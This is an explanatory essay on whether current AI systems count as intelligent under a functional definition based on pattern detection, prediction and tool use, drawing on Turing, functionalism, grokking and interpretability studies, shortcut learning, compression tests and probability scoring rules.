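# Are current AI systems intelligent? A functional definition based on pattern detection, prediction and tool use

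## The question and the functional definition

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computer science that builds machines to do work for which people need intelligence, such as playing chess or proving a theorem. Since the first digital computers, researchers and philosophers have argued about whether such machines are themselves intelligent. The public joined the argument after November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, a program that holds conversations in ordinary language. People disagree partly because some use "intelligent" to mean skilled at hard tasks and others use it to mean having an inner life, and they don't notice the difference. One remedy is a functional definition, which defines a thing by what it does and leaves aside what it consists of or feels. Under one such definition, a system is intelligent to the extent that it detects patterns, predicts, and uses tools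 to change its environment.

Most of the systems in dispute are neural networks, which are programs made of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the products and passes a result to the next layer. Training, rather than a programmer, sets the weights. They start out random, so the output is worthless at first. The training procedure compares the output with the correct one, calculates which way to adjust each weight to reduce the error, changes all the weights slightly, and repeats this over a great many examples. *On a Functional Definition of Intelligence* (Sritriratanarak and Garcia, 2023) treats this as a clear case of learning, because a network that sorts its inputs badly before training sorts them well afterwards.

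A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing. Its developers usually train it further to answer questions and carry out tasks. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. An agent is a system that works in a loop: it observes, chooses an action, sees the result and chooses again. An LLM becomes an agent when someone gives it a tool, such as a web browser, and lets it run in this loop. Researchers compare systems using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring them. Many AI systems are not built for conversation. AlphaFold, for example, only predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from its sequence of amino acids. It does this better than any human scientist, according to IBM's explainer *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?*

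### Intelligence, generality and consciousness

Someone who asks whether an AI system is intelligent may want to know whether it can do everything a person can do, or whether it has experiences. These are different questions, and much confusion comes from answering one with evidence about another.

Generality is breadth of ability, which can vary separately from skill at any one task. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that defeated the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, was superb at chess and useless for anything else. In *Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares observe that people cannot learn to play chess as well as the best programs do, but that a person's ability to learn and solve new problems is immensely more general than Deep Blue's. Pointing out that a chess program cannot make coffee therefore shows that the program is narrow but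 doesn't establish that it lacks intelligence.

A system is conscious if it feels or experiences anything. At the start of the debate about machine thought, the mathematician Alan Turing treated consciousness as a separate question. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), he granted that there is some mystery about consciousness but denied that anyone has to solve it before finding out what machines can do. Sritriratanarak and Garcia also separate autonomy and agency from intelligence. A mobile robot that drives without remote control is autonomous in the engineer's sense, and a simple controller that holds a variable at a set value has a goal and makes decisions toward it. Neither needs intelligence to do this, so autonomy and agency are poor evidence of intelligence.

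Even someone who answers yes to both questions needs a separate argument for each. In an essay for the Long Now Foundation, Blaise Agüera y Arcas (2025), a Google researcher and the most prominent recent defender of a functional view, holds that present AI models are both intelligent and conscious. The case for consciousness, however, rests on an extra claim, that consciousness is the ability to model other minds, including their models of one's own mind. A reader can reject that claim and still accept the case for intelligence. The philosophers Susan Schneider and David Chalmers have imagined a silicon system that behaves exactly as a brain does but experiences nothing. If such a system is possible, intelligent behavior cannot settle whether a system feels anything, so the question of intelligence has to be answered separately.

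### Defining a thing by what it does

In *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares explain their definition of intelligence by comparing intelligence to engines. They imagine asking a physicist what an engine is. The physicist might point to a rocket engine, a combustion engine and a hamster wheel as examples, and to a rock as something that isn't one. Pressed for a definition, the physicist would call an engine anything that converts non-mechanical energy into motion. Inside, a rocket, an electric motor and a hamster's leg muscles have almost nothing else in common. Yudkowsky and Soares think intelligence is the same sort of thing, so anything that does the work of intelligence is intelligent, whatever its insides look like.

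Some words are defined by what a thing does, and others by what it is made of. The entry on functionalism in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2008) illustrates the difference with mousetraps and diamonds. Anything that traps or kills mice is a mousetrap, whatever it is made of. A diamond must be carbon in a particular crystal structure, so a stone that glitters and cuts glass just as well is still a fake if it has the wrong structure. Much of the disagreement over machine intelligence is about which kind of definition intelligence needs. If intelligence is like a mousetrap, we can find out whether a machine has it by watching what the machine does, but if it is like a diamond, a machine could perform excellently without being intelligent.

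Everyday practice supports a functional definition. People call a colleague intelligent because of something the colleague did, such as seeing the flaw in a plan or correctly guessing how a negotiation would go, without inspecting the colleague's neurons. This is a decent but not conclusive reason to define intelligence by function, because people who judge each other by performance also assume that they all have much the same kind of brain. That assumption doesn't hold for a machine, and the two sides disagree about whether judging intelligence by performance depends on it.

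Philosophers use the term "multiple realizability" for the idea that different materials can perform the same function. It is common in biology. In an interview with Crockett (2025), *Is There Anything "Artificial" About Artificial Intelligence?*, Agüera y Arcas points to the wings of insects and birds, which are made of completely different materials but both serve for flight. An excerpt from his book *What Is Intelligence?* (2025) gives the example of a future artificial kidney full of carbon nanotubes, which would be a kidney because of what it does in a body, regardless of its materials.

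Functionalism in the philosophy of mind is a much more ambitious doctrine than a functional definition of intelligence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Functionalism* (2004) describes it as the view that what makes something a thought, a desire or a pain is solely its role in the system it belongs to. On a deliberately crude version, pain is whatever state bodily injury tends to cause and that in turn tends to cause distress, a wish to be rid of it, and wincing. A Martian with silicon insides could then be in pain. A functional definition of intelligence also looks to function, but it requires accepting far less of the doctrine. Someone may hold that pain depends on having the right sort of nerves and still define intelligence by what a system does.

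A functional definition can also take account of what goes on inside a system. Behaviorism, an older school, tried to explain minds through outward behavior alone, but the same belief can lead to different behavior in different people. For example, someone who expects rain takes an umbrella only if they mind getting wet. Functionalists therefore also describe internal states, by how each one affects the others. Sritriratanarak and Garcia are stricter. They hold that a test of intelligence should look only at inputs and outputs, which engineers call black-box testing, so that nobody can dismiss a machine because humans do not think that way. We can learn a lot from such tests, especially on cases the system has never met. It is less clear whether they are always enough, and the standard puzzle is a lookup table, a stored list that pairs every possible input with an answer.

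Turing's paper is an early use of functional thinking about machines, and it contains two ideas that later writers tend to confuse. The lesser-known one is that a digital computer with enough memory and speed can reproduce the behavior of any machine that moves between distinct states. Turing's example is a wheel that clicks through a third of a turn every second unless somebody holds it with a lever, and a lamp that lights in one of the wheel's three positions. One table gives the wheel's next position for every combination of present position and lever setting, and another gives the state of the lamp for every position. Given these tables, a computer can reproduce the device's behavior without containing a wheel. It follows that all digital computers are in a sense equivalent. Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine, planned in the nineteenth century and never finished, was to run on wheels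 and cards, so Turing concluded that the electricity shared by modern computers and nervous systems is a superficial likeness. Anyone looking for real similarities, he wrote, should look for "mathematical analogies of function".

Turing's famous imitation game first has a man and a woman in one room and an interrogator in another, communicating by typed messages. The interrogator tries to work out which is the woman, while the man tries to mislead and the woman tries to help. Turing then puts a machine in the man's place and asks whether the interrogator will be wrong as often. He proposed this question as a replacement for "Can machines think?", which he thought too meaningless to discuss. He predicted that in about fifty years, computers would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 percent chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes.

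Turing's imitation game is functional in spirit because it judges a machine by its performance and hides its body. As Turing recognized, though, it would be far too narrow as a definition. A man pretending to be a computer would give himself away by his slow and inaccurate arithmetic, and a machine might likewise do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what a man does. Failing the game would therefore prove little, although passing would count in a machine's favor. AlphaFold, for example, would fail immediately because it can't hold a conversation. A definition modeled on that of an engine doesn't require imitation, because it depends on what a system does and not on whether it works the way a human does.

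In the Long Now essay, Agüera y Arcas draws a bolder conclusion: if intelligence is a matter of function, then imitating it is the real thing, just as one computer running another's program computes the same results. The inference is sound, but it depends on the premise that intelligence is a matter of function. Turing proved that a second machine can compute whatever a first one computes, but not that being intelligent consists in computing something. People who think intelligence is like diamond, which is defined by what it is made of, will reject that premise.

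### Where the three functions come from

The definition by pattern detection, prediction and tool use combines several earlier ones and seems to have no single author. The idea that prediction is basic goes back at least to the German scientist Hermann von Helmholtz in the 1860s. The closest earlier wording is in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, where Yudkowsky (2002) writes that intelligence is an evolutionary advantage because it lets us "model, predict, and manipulate reality". This explains why intelligence evolved and does not define it, but Yudkowsky also arranges these abilities into four increasingly demanding tests for an internal model. The model must first correspond to sensory data, then predict data that have not yet arrived, and then be good enough for choosing between actions by their results. In the fourth test, the organism must be able to start from an outcome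 it wants and reason backward to the actions that would produce it.

In the same chapter, Yudkowsky warns against making a theory out of the phrase. He blames the past failures of AI on the search for a single essence of intelligence, and describes the human mind as a large assembly of specialized, interdependent parts. This is consistent with a short definition of what intelligence does, because such a definition gives no reason to expect simple machinery. A jet engine's function can be stated in one line even though its manual fills a shelf.

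Agüera y Arcas reaches nearly the same definition from biology. The preface to *What Is Intelligence?*, published online by Antikythera (2025), defines intelligence as "the ability to model, predict, and influence one's future". The Harvard Gazette's *Artificial intelligence may not be artificial*, a report on a talk from the same year, shortens this to predicting and influencing the future. In an interview with the Poggio Lab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Agüera y Arcas links prediction to influence through choice, explaining that a brain is useful because it predicts several possible futures, one for each thing the animal might do, and picks the best one. Choosing this way requires the probability of each future given the past and an action, P(future | past, action), for every available action, as well as a way to rank the results, whereas forecasting without acting requires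 only P(future | past).

The word "one's" in this definition limits which systems count as intelligent. Agüera y Arcas ties intelligence to life and to persisting through time, so that every living thing is intelligent to some degree. Read strictly, the definition would exclude a chess program, which has no stake in its own future, or include it only as part of a larger living system. Agüera y Arcas does at times extend "life" to cover technology as a whole. The three-part definition omits "one's", so a system can qualify by predicting and changing a position on a chessboard as well as its own prospects.

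Yudkowsky and Soares use two functions, prediction and steering, where steering means acting to bring about a particular outcome. They separate the two because success means something different in each. Predictions can be checked against what happens, and a standard score is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. As two forecasters with the same information improve, their forecasts therefore converge. Skill at steering doesn't determine which outcome to pursue, so two equally skilled generals on opposite sides of a war may want opposite things. A theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern supports this distinction. Roughly, anything that pursues some outcomes over others either wastes resources or behaves as if it had a set of probabilities and a utility function, which is a rule for how much of one outcome is worth how much of another. The probabilities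 can be checked against the facts, but nothing comparable determines the utility function.

Prediction and steering overlap in practice, since predicting the physical world well sometimes requires an experiment, and experiments take planning. But Yudkowsky and Soares choose examples that are close to pure cases, and these show how broad the definition is. The stock market predicts, in that today's share price is a fair guide to tomorrow's, because anyone who knows better can profit by trading until the price is right. Stockfish, a chess program stronger than any human player, steers the game towards checkmate whatever its opponent tries. Both do the work of intelligence in one narrow field, though their internal workings have very little in common.

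These accounts all include prediction and some form of acting on the world, but they differ on what comes first. Yudkowsky and Agüera y Arcas begin with a model, while Yudkowsky and Soares treat that step as part of prediction. Pattern detection means finding a regularity in data that also holds for unseen cases. It is a more modest starting point than a model and is easier to test on its own. A program that sorts photographs of skin into healthy and diseased has found a regularity, whether or not it has anything like a model of how disease works. Tool use means using something outside the system, such as a search engine or an instrument, to reach a result. It is one way of modifying an environment, which a system can also do without tools.

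Definitions of this general form are common enough that people keep reinventing them. *The Nature of Intelligence*, a post on the forum LessWrong, defines intelligence as the ability to build models of reality and use them to predict and to guide action, and presents this definition as new and unifying. Sritriratanarak and Garcia also want a functional definition, but they divide intelligence into learning, knowledge and reasoning. They still reach a similar verdict on language models, which they consider somewhat intelligent.

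### The argument and where critics resist it

With the definition in hand, the case for calling present systems intelligent is short.

1. To be intelligent is to perform certain functions: detecting patterns, predicting, and changing the environment to reach a result, with tools or without.
2. Performance of these functions comes in degrees, and a system can perform them in a single field.
3. Some present AI systems perform them.
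4. Therefore those systems are intelligent, some of them narrowly and some more broadly.

Premise 1 is a proposal about how to use a word, so nobody can refute it in quite the way they could refute a factual claim, but it is still open to criticism. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap held that a sharpened definition should stay reasonably close to the ordinary concept and be exact, simple and fruitful for further inquiry. Most of the famous objections amount to saying that premise 1 strays too far from the ordinary concept. Those who think intelligence requires consciousness, a living body or a soul reject it outright. So did the philosopher John Searle, who remarked that a simulated storm leaves nobody wet. Others reject it because it seems to count too many things as intelligent, even thermostats.

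Another worry is that the definition was chosen because machines meet it. Reason's review *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* accuses Yudkowsky and Soares of a "linguistic sleight of hand" that puts their conclusion into the definition of intelligence. The review's target is their forecast of catastrophe, a much larger claim than premise 4, but the worry applies here too. Yudkowsky had described the same trick in 2002, in which researchers promised a recognizable person, redefined "intelligent", and delivered something with most of the functions missing. His remedy was to be liberal about how a machine gets its results and strict about the results. Defenders of premise 1 have to show that their definition is liberal only about how the results are achieved.

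Some people object to premise 2 because they think breadth is essential to intelligence. The AI researcher François Chollet argued in 2019 that skill at one task, however great, is not a sufficient measure of intelligence, and Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter built breadth into a mathematical formula for it. On such a view, Stockfish is skilled at chess but not intelligent. The physicist David Deutsch goes further and credits human beings with a universal capacity for reasoning that no one yet knows how to program. This suggests that intelligence has a threshold, whereas premise 2 treats it as a matter of degree. People who accept that intelligence comes in degrees still disagree about whether it fits on a single scale. Sritriratanarak and Garcia treat it as one continuous variable. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026), a philosophical paper, denies that it is a single linear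 quantity, as does Agüera y Arcas. The argument is compatible with either view, since it requires only that a system can perform each function more or less well.

Premise 3 is empirical, and doubts about it mainly concern language models. In The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes them as networks trained to mimic human language, which do excellently on some problems and then fail on others that look much the same. If a model did nothing but mimic, it would have stored its examples without finding any regularity that carries over to new cases, so it would not be detecting patterns in the required sense. An older school of AI researchers held that neural networks could never reason because reasoning needs explicit symbols and rules, which is also a prediction about performance. None of these doubts apply to Stockfish, which wins its chess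 games.

A person can also accept all the premises, agree that a chatbot is intelligent in the defined sense, and still advise against saying so in public, because listeners will hear "intelligent" and think of a person.

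## Detecting patterns

To train a neural network to distinguish healthy skin from diseased skin, engineers collect photographs that doctors have labeled and feed in each one as a list of numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel in each color. The network returns a probability of disease. The training procedure usually scores the error as minus the logarithm of the probability the network gave to the correct label. As training lowers this error, units in the first layers of an image network typically come to respond to edges and patches of color. Later layers combine these into textures and shapes, and the last layer weighs the combinations for and against each label. Researchers call these learned detectors features.

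A network with millions of weights can label every training photograph correctly by storing the answers, so a perfect score on those photographs proves very little. Engineers therefore hold some photographs back and test the network on them afterwards to estimate its generalization error, the error rate to expect on new cases from the same source as the training examples. If a new case x has the correct label y and the network returns the label f(x), the generalization error is the probability that f(x) differs from y. Measuring it exactly would take an endless supply of cases, but the held-back photographs give a good estimate. With 1,000 of them and a true error rate of 10 percent, the estimate will usually be within two percentage points of the true rate.

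### Why finding a pattern compresses the data

There are 10,000 ways to add two whole numbers from 0 to 99. Suppose a machine receives the answers to 8,000 of these sums, chosen at random, and stores them in a table. Each answer is one of 199 numbers, from 0 to 198, so storing it takes log₂ 199, or about 7.64, bits. (A bit is the information in one yes-or-no choice.) The whole table takes about 61,000 bits. Some answers are more common than others, since a hundred of the sums come to 99 and only one comes to 198, but using shorter codes for the common answers would save only about a quarter of a bit per answer. The table has no entries for the other 2,000 sums, so someone relying on it alone can do no better than guess 99 every time, which would be right about once in a hundred.

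In the programming language Python, the rule of addition takes 14 characters, or 112 bits. This count leaves out the instructions for adding, which are built into Python. Writing those out too, with carrying, might take a few thousand bits. Either way, the rule stays the same length however many sums there are, and it gets all of the remaining 2,000 right.

A counting argument shows why the shorter description also works on new cases. A programming language chosen before anyone sees the data has fewer than 2²⁰¹ programs of 200 bits or less. If a program gets more than 2 percent of all the sums wrong, the chance that it still gets 8,000 randomly chosen sums right is less than 0.98⁸⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 10⁷⁰. Multiplying by the number of short programs gives a chance of only about one in five billion that any of them is this inaccurate and still fits the data. A program this short that fits all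 8,000 sums is therefore almost certain to be right on at least 98 percent of the total. A table of 61,000 bits gives no such assurance, because a table that size could fit any 8,000 answers, including nonsense.

Unlike in arithmetic, a useful rule for real data may have exceptions. The total length to compare is then the length of the rule plus the bits needed to record its errors. The theoretical limit of this kind of compression is an object's Kolmogorov complexity, which *Bounding phenotype transition probabilities via conditional complexity* defines as the length of the shortest program that generates the object and then halts. A string such as 010101010101 has low complexity, while a random string has high complexity because it has no pattern to exploit.

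A system that gives probabilities can also compress data. *LUMI* (2026), a paper on image compression, explains that the ideal code length for a symbol, in bits, is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability the model gives it. A symbol with a probability of one half takes one bit and a symbol with a probability of 1 in 1,024 takes ten, so better predictions make smaller files. *Large Language Models for Lossless Image Compression* (2024) recounts that Grégoire Delétang and colleagues used language models in this way to compress grayscale pictures further than PNG, a standard image format, does. *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* offers the explanation that training on a great variety of sequences also trains a model to pick up the regularities of a new sequence as it reads it. The result is impressive but slightly overstates how well the models compress, because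 unpacking the file also requires the language model, which is vastly larger than the picture.

### Rules and memorized answers in small networks

The addition example leaves open whether a neural network will learn the table or the rule. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, tested almost exactly this question on small networks. They built tables for operations such as addition and division modulo 97, which is arithmetic on a clock with 97 hours, where 0 follows 96. They replaced every number with an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 5 comes after 4. They trained each network on part of a table and then had it fill in the rest.

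In the best-known run, a network trained on half of the division table got nearly all of that half right within 1,000 steps. It seemed only to have memorized the answers, since it showed hardly any success on the unseen half until about step 100,000. Then its accuracy on the unseen half began to climb, and it came close to 100 percent after nearly a million steps. Power and colleagues called this delayed improvement "grokking". It did not happen for x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, where the networks only memorized within the allotted training, even with 95 percent of the table. On a task of combining permutations of five objects, with 25 to 30 percent of the table available, removing one percentage point of the data increased the training needed by 40 to 50 percent.

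High accuracy on unseen cases is strong evidence that a network has found a rule, but doesn't reveal which rule. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked it out for one network by examining its weights. Theirs was a small transformer, the type of network behind LLMs, and it trained on 30 percent of the 12,769 sums modulo 113. After about 10,000 passes through the data, it got nearly all the others right. It did so by turning addition into rotation. The network represents a number a as an angle on a circle, 2πka/113, where k is a whole number that sets how many times the circle goes around as a runs from 0 to 113. It combines the angles for a and b using the identities for sines and cosines that students learn in trigonometry. Then it scores each possible answer c by

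cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113),

which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct sum.

One value of k would not be enough. With k = 1, an answer that is off by one scores 0.998, barely below the right answer's 1. The network adds up the scores for several values of k, mainly 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If these five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and an answer that is off by one scores about −2. Nanda and colleagues confirmed the account by removing frequencies from the network. Its accuracy fell to chance without these five, and improved slightly without the other 95 percent.

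This is strong evidence that the network found a rule. People don't add this way, and nobody gave the network the rule or any indication that the symbols stood for numbers. The rotation mechanism developed gradually while memorized answers still controlled the output. Accuracy jumped suddenly later, when weight decay removed those answers. Weight decay is a routine part of many training procedures that continually shrinks all the weights, so that only those that contribute enough to the network's performance survive. It penalizes complexity, much as counting bits does in the addition example.

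It is less clear how strongly grokking depends on such a penalty. Nanda and colleagues found no grokking without one, and Power and colleagues found that weight decay more than halved the data needed compared with most other adjustments. But the famous division run used no weight decay. Researchers are still working out the details even for modular addition. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) traces a two-layer network's final frequencies back to its random starting weights.

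Large models may not learn everything this dramatically. *Omnigrok* (2022) reports grokking on handwritten digits, film reviews and molecules, but the effect was weaker and took a somewhat unusual setup to produce. The results from small networks still show that ordinary training can turn a network that has memorized its examples into one that applies a general rule.

### What neurons in large models respond to

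Nobody can analyze an entire LLM as completely as Nanda and colleagues analyzed their small transformer, but researchers can study what its individual units, called neurons, respond to. For several years the results were discouraging, because many neurons responded to mixtures of seemingly unrelated things. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, gave the example of a neuron in an image network that responded to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars (Anthropic, 2023). Many researchers concluded that when a network has too few neurons to represent each concept separately, it uses the same neurons for unrelated concepts. They trained additional programs to separate these concepts into features, and then traced how the features interact to produce an output. Anthropic (2025) calls these processes circuits.

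In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (autumn 2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire estimated that about 90 percent of neurons in one open language model have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. Another 7 percent or so have two related jobs. Cammarata had helped to establish the older view that many neurons have several unrelated jobs, but now thinks this was a misreading of the evidence. On the new account, a neuron's jobs often look unrelated only because it has grown outward from an original pattern. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain those letters in sequence. Similarly, a small image network may have a single neuron for cars, while a larger one has many, each for a particular kind of car. This is what one would expect of a system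 that compresses, since a smaller network has room only for coarser patterns. As Cammarata admits, the 90 percent figure depends on what counts as a single job and on how weak an activation must be to be ignored.

Cammarata's colleagues ran more formal tests in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). When they silenced the weakest 92.2 percent of the activations they studied in another open model, its prediction error rose by only 2.9 percent. They also had AI agents write a short description of what each neuron detects. A second model used these descriptions to predict with 95 percent accuracy which passages would make the neuron fire, though the test was easy because the alternatives were random passages. More impressively, the descriptions made it possible to write new text that excited neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of ten billion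 tokens (words or pieces of words), which would not happen if the neurons merely stored passages from their training.

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) objected that the 2.9 percent figure came from a single model. It tested 23 models, allowing each the same rise in error. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons, but the number needed for each token still rose, from about 14,000 in the smallest version of Google's Gemma 3 to about 286,000 in the largest. This is a good reason to doubt that anyone will soon understand a whole LLM by examining its neurons, but not to doubt that the neurons detect patterns.

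Independent work also supports the claim that neurons keep unrelated concepts apart. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined what each neuron adds to a model's output and found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the sampled cases. One neuron adds the word "John" both when the text is about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. The two inputs have almost nothing in common except the name that completes them, so anyone who studied only the inputs would have concluded that the neuron mixes unrelated concepts.

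These findings are very hard to reconcile with the idea that LLMs only memorize, although they do memorize parts of some training texts and can recite them.

### Shortcuts and irrelevant details

A network can also learn a real pattern that is the wrong one for its task, which researchers call shortcut learning. In 2018 John Zech and colleagues trained networks to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from two American hospital systems. About 34 percent of the images from one system showed pneumonia, compared with about 1 percent from the other. An image's origin was therefore a strong clue to the diagnosis, and a network could identify the origin almost perfectly. On images held back from training from the same two systems, the network scored a diseased image higher than a healthy one 93 percent of the time. That figure was about 82 percent on images from a third system, where the clue was useless.

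The held-back images had failed to expose the problem because they came from the same source as the training images and contained the same clue. François Chollet's degrees of generalization help to describe what went wrong. *Neural networks for abstraction and reasoning* describes local generalization as handling new examples in a familiar domain, and broad generalization as adapting to a wider range of situations, including some the system's creator could not have foreseen. Extreme generalization extends to entirely unknown tasks. A low generalization error, in the standard sense, guarantees only local generalization. The X-ray network had detected a pattern, so it satisfies the first part of the functional definition, but to a lower degree than its test score suggested.

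Language models have shown a similar weakness in arithmetic. In October 2024, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple took school word problems that models could already solve and added a detail that sounds relevant but doesn't change the answer. In one problem, a boy picks kiwis on three days, and five of the last batch are a bit smaller than average. The small ones still count, but some models subtracted them. Accuracy on the altered problems dropped by about 65 percentage points for Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, and by about 17 for o1-preview, then OpenAI's strongest model at reasoning. Schoolchildren make this mistake too, but the size of the drop suggests that some models had learned to turn each number in the text into a step of the calculation. This is a pattern in school exercises, which rarely include unneeded numbers, and not a rule of arithmetic.

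Much better models have since replaced the ones that got these scores, and even in 2024 the stronger model's score fell far less than the weaker one's. Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* recounts how Liam Price, a 23-year-old amateur, used ChatGPT in 2026 to solve a problem about sets of whole numbers that had been open for 60 years. The model supplied the main idea and mathematicians verified it. Language models can therefore do more than repeat stored solutions. But a 2026 model might still subtract the small kiwis, because success on hard problems is a poor guide to which easy ones a model will get wrong. The Yale Review reports that Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI, thinks the weakness is fundamental because models generalize "dramatically worse than people", and he sees no easy fix.

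### Zenil's compression test

In most tests of AI systems, including the picture puzzles of the ARC-AGI benchmarks, a system must give the answer that an intelligent person would give. Hector Zenil of King's College London thinks this measures resemblance to people, and he and several colleagues devised a test that measures compression instead. Zenil argues in the interview with Nautilus that compression is more or less the history of science. Astronomers recorded the planets' positions for centuries, then found a few laws from which anyone can calculate them.

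The test, named SuperARC, covers abstraction and prediction. *The future of fundamental science led by generative closed-loop artificial intelligence*, a paper on automated science, briefly describes the test and contrasts its use of "recursive compression" with statistical pattern matching. For example, a system that has to produce the numbers 1, 4, 9, 16, 25 and 36 can write a program that lists them, or one that squares each whole number in turn. Both programs reproduce the data, but only squaring gives the next number. Zenil's team gave ChatGPT, DeepSeek and other leading models increasingly complex problems in abstraction, in working backward from data to whatever produced them, and in predicting and generating short sequences.

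The models did poorly. Their performance dropped when problems became only slightly harder, even if the type stayed the same, and some newer versions did worse than their predecessors. Zenil concludes that the models recombine things they have seen and have no other method when those aren't enough. On this account, the newer versions did worse because their developers optimize them for tests modeled on people.

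The strongest evidence here is the failure on slightly harder problems of a familiar type, because a system that had found the general rule should have little trouble with them. The rest of the evidence is weaker than it looks. Zenil's team aimed to test for superintelligence, which they define as flawless abstraction and prediction. People don't meet that definition either, so a system can fall short of it and still be quite intelligent. Also, no procedure can calculate Kolmogorov complexity in general, so every practical test relies on an approximation. For short sequences, the choice of programming language can also determine which description is shortest.

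The decline of the newer models can also be interpreted in more than one way. Models from the same period have helped to settle open problems in mathematics, and a measure that falls as those abilities rise may be missing something important. Zenil replies that the systems behind the mathematical results are no longer pure language models, because developers have connected them to programs that reason with explicit symbols. That may be true, but it is evidence only against the language model. Finding out whether the whole system detects patterns requires testing the whole system. Zenil also no longer gives much support to the view that LLMs are parrots. In the same interview, Zenil says that the people who expected pattern matching and more data to suffice were more right than they had seemed, and that the models compress a model of the world.

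### Correlations and interventions

Some defenders of AI go further and hold that every intelligence, having nothing else to work with, must extract structure from correlational data, which are data about what occurs together with what. An article that credits AI with human-level intelligence makes this claim in reply to critics who say that language models only learn correlations. If people also learn only from correlations, the criticism has no force. The statistician Andrew Gelman discussed the claim in a June 2026 blog post, *To what extent is it true that “All intelligence, human or artificial…”*. He thinks it can make sense to credit chatbots, and even robots that play ping-pong, with human-level intelligence, but he warns that people often attribute to chatbots an understanding they don't have.

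The claim is false if taken literally. A baby who repeatedly drops a spoon from a high chair is running an experiment, as is a physician who gives a drug to a randomly chosen half of the patients, so neither is relying on correlations they happened to observe. Stockfish can work out the consequences of a move from the rules of chess. In much AI training, an agent learns by trial and error from the results of its own actions. LLMs learn from text only as sequences of words, but some of that text reports the results of experiments that people carried out.

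The claim is partly true, because learning from correlations is a large part of intelligence. *Intelligence is whatever machines cannot (yet) do* (2024), an earlier post on Gelman's blog, points out that people are also poor at working out causes, which is hard for anyone without randomized trials. That is a fair reply to critics who hold machines to a standard that people don't meet, but knowing correlations is still not the same as knowing causes.

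Causal Analysis in Theory and Practice (2019), the blog of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, explains that any solution to a causal problem must rest on causal assumptions, which methods that only fit curves to data cannot represent. Suppose half of a company's employees drink a lot of coffee, and 90 percent of them sleep badly, compared with 10 percent of the others. A pattern detector will easily find this correlation and generalize well. It can guess how a new employee sleeps from how much coffee they drink, and will be right nine times out of ten. Now suppose the company is considering a ban on coffee. A ban will cut the share of bad sleepers from 50 percent to 10 percent if coffee causes the bad sleep, but will leave it at 50 percent if bad sleep drives people to coffee. The data and the detector's error rate are the same in both cases, so more data of this kind cannot show which is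 true. The company could find out by taking coffee away from a randomly chosen group of employees and seeing how they sleep.

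## Predicting what comes next

Predicting means assigning probabilities to things one has not yet observed. Many useful predictions don't require knowing what causes what, as when the company in the coffee example guesses how a new employee sleeps. A single outcome can't prove an 80 percent forecast right, because the event either happens or doesn't. Comparing forecasters therefore requires a scoring rule, which turns a stated probability and an outcome into a number. Under some natural-looking rules, forecasters do best by misreporting what they believe.

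### How to score a probability

Suppose a forecaster knows that the chance of rain is 80 percent. Under the simplest scoring rule, the forecaster's score is the probability they gave to what actually happened. An honest report scores 0.8 when it rains and 0.2 when it stays dry, so it averages 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. A report of 100 percent scores 1 when it rains and 0 when it stays dry, so it averages 0.80, and the forecaster does better by exaggerating. Yudkowsky and Soares use the same numbers in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They give the honest average as 0.64, which omits the 0.2 × 0.2 term, but their conclusion still holds.

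The log score instead awards the natural logarithm of the probability given to whatever happened. Probabilities are at most 1, so the score is never above zero, and a score closer to zero is better. The honest forecaster now averages 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2, or about −0.50. Reporting 99 percent averages 0.8 ln 0.99 + 0.2 ln 0.01, or about −0.93. Reporting 100 percent is infinitely bad on average, because one time in five the forecaster has ruled out what then happens. In general, if the true chance is p and the forecaster reports q, the average score is

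p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q),

which is highest when q = p.

Other scoring rules also reward honesty. The Brier score, which is common in forecasting tournaments, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and in the rain example an honest forecast averages 0.16 and a certain one 0.20. Yudkowsky and Soares single out the log score because it is the only one of these rules that also gives the same total however a question is divided. If a forecaster gives an 80 percent chance of a blue sky and a 90 percent chance of dry ground if the sky is blue, the chance of both is 72 percent, and ln 0.72 equals ln 0.8 + ln 0.9.

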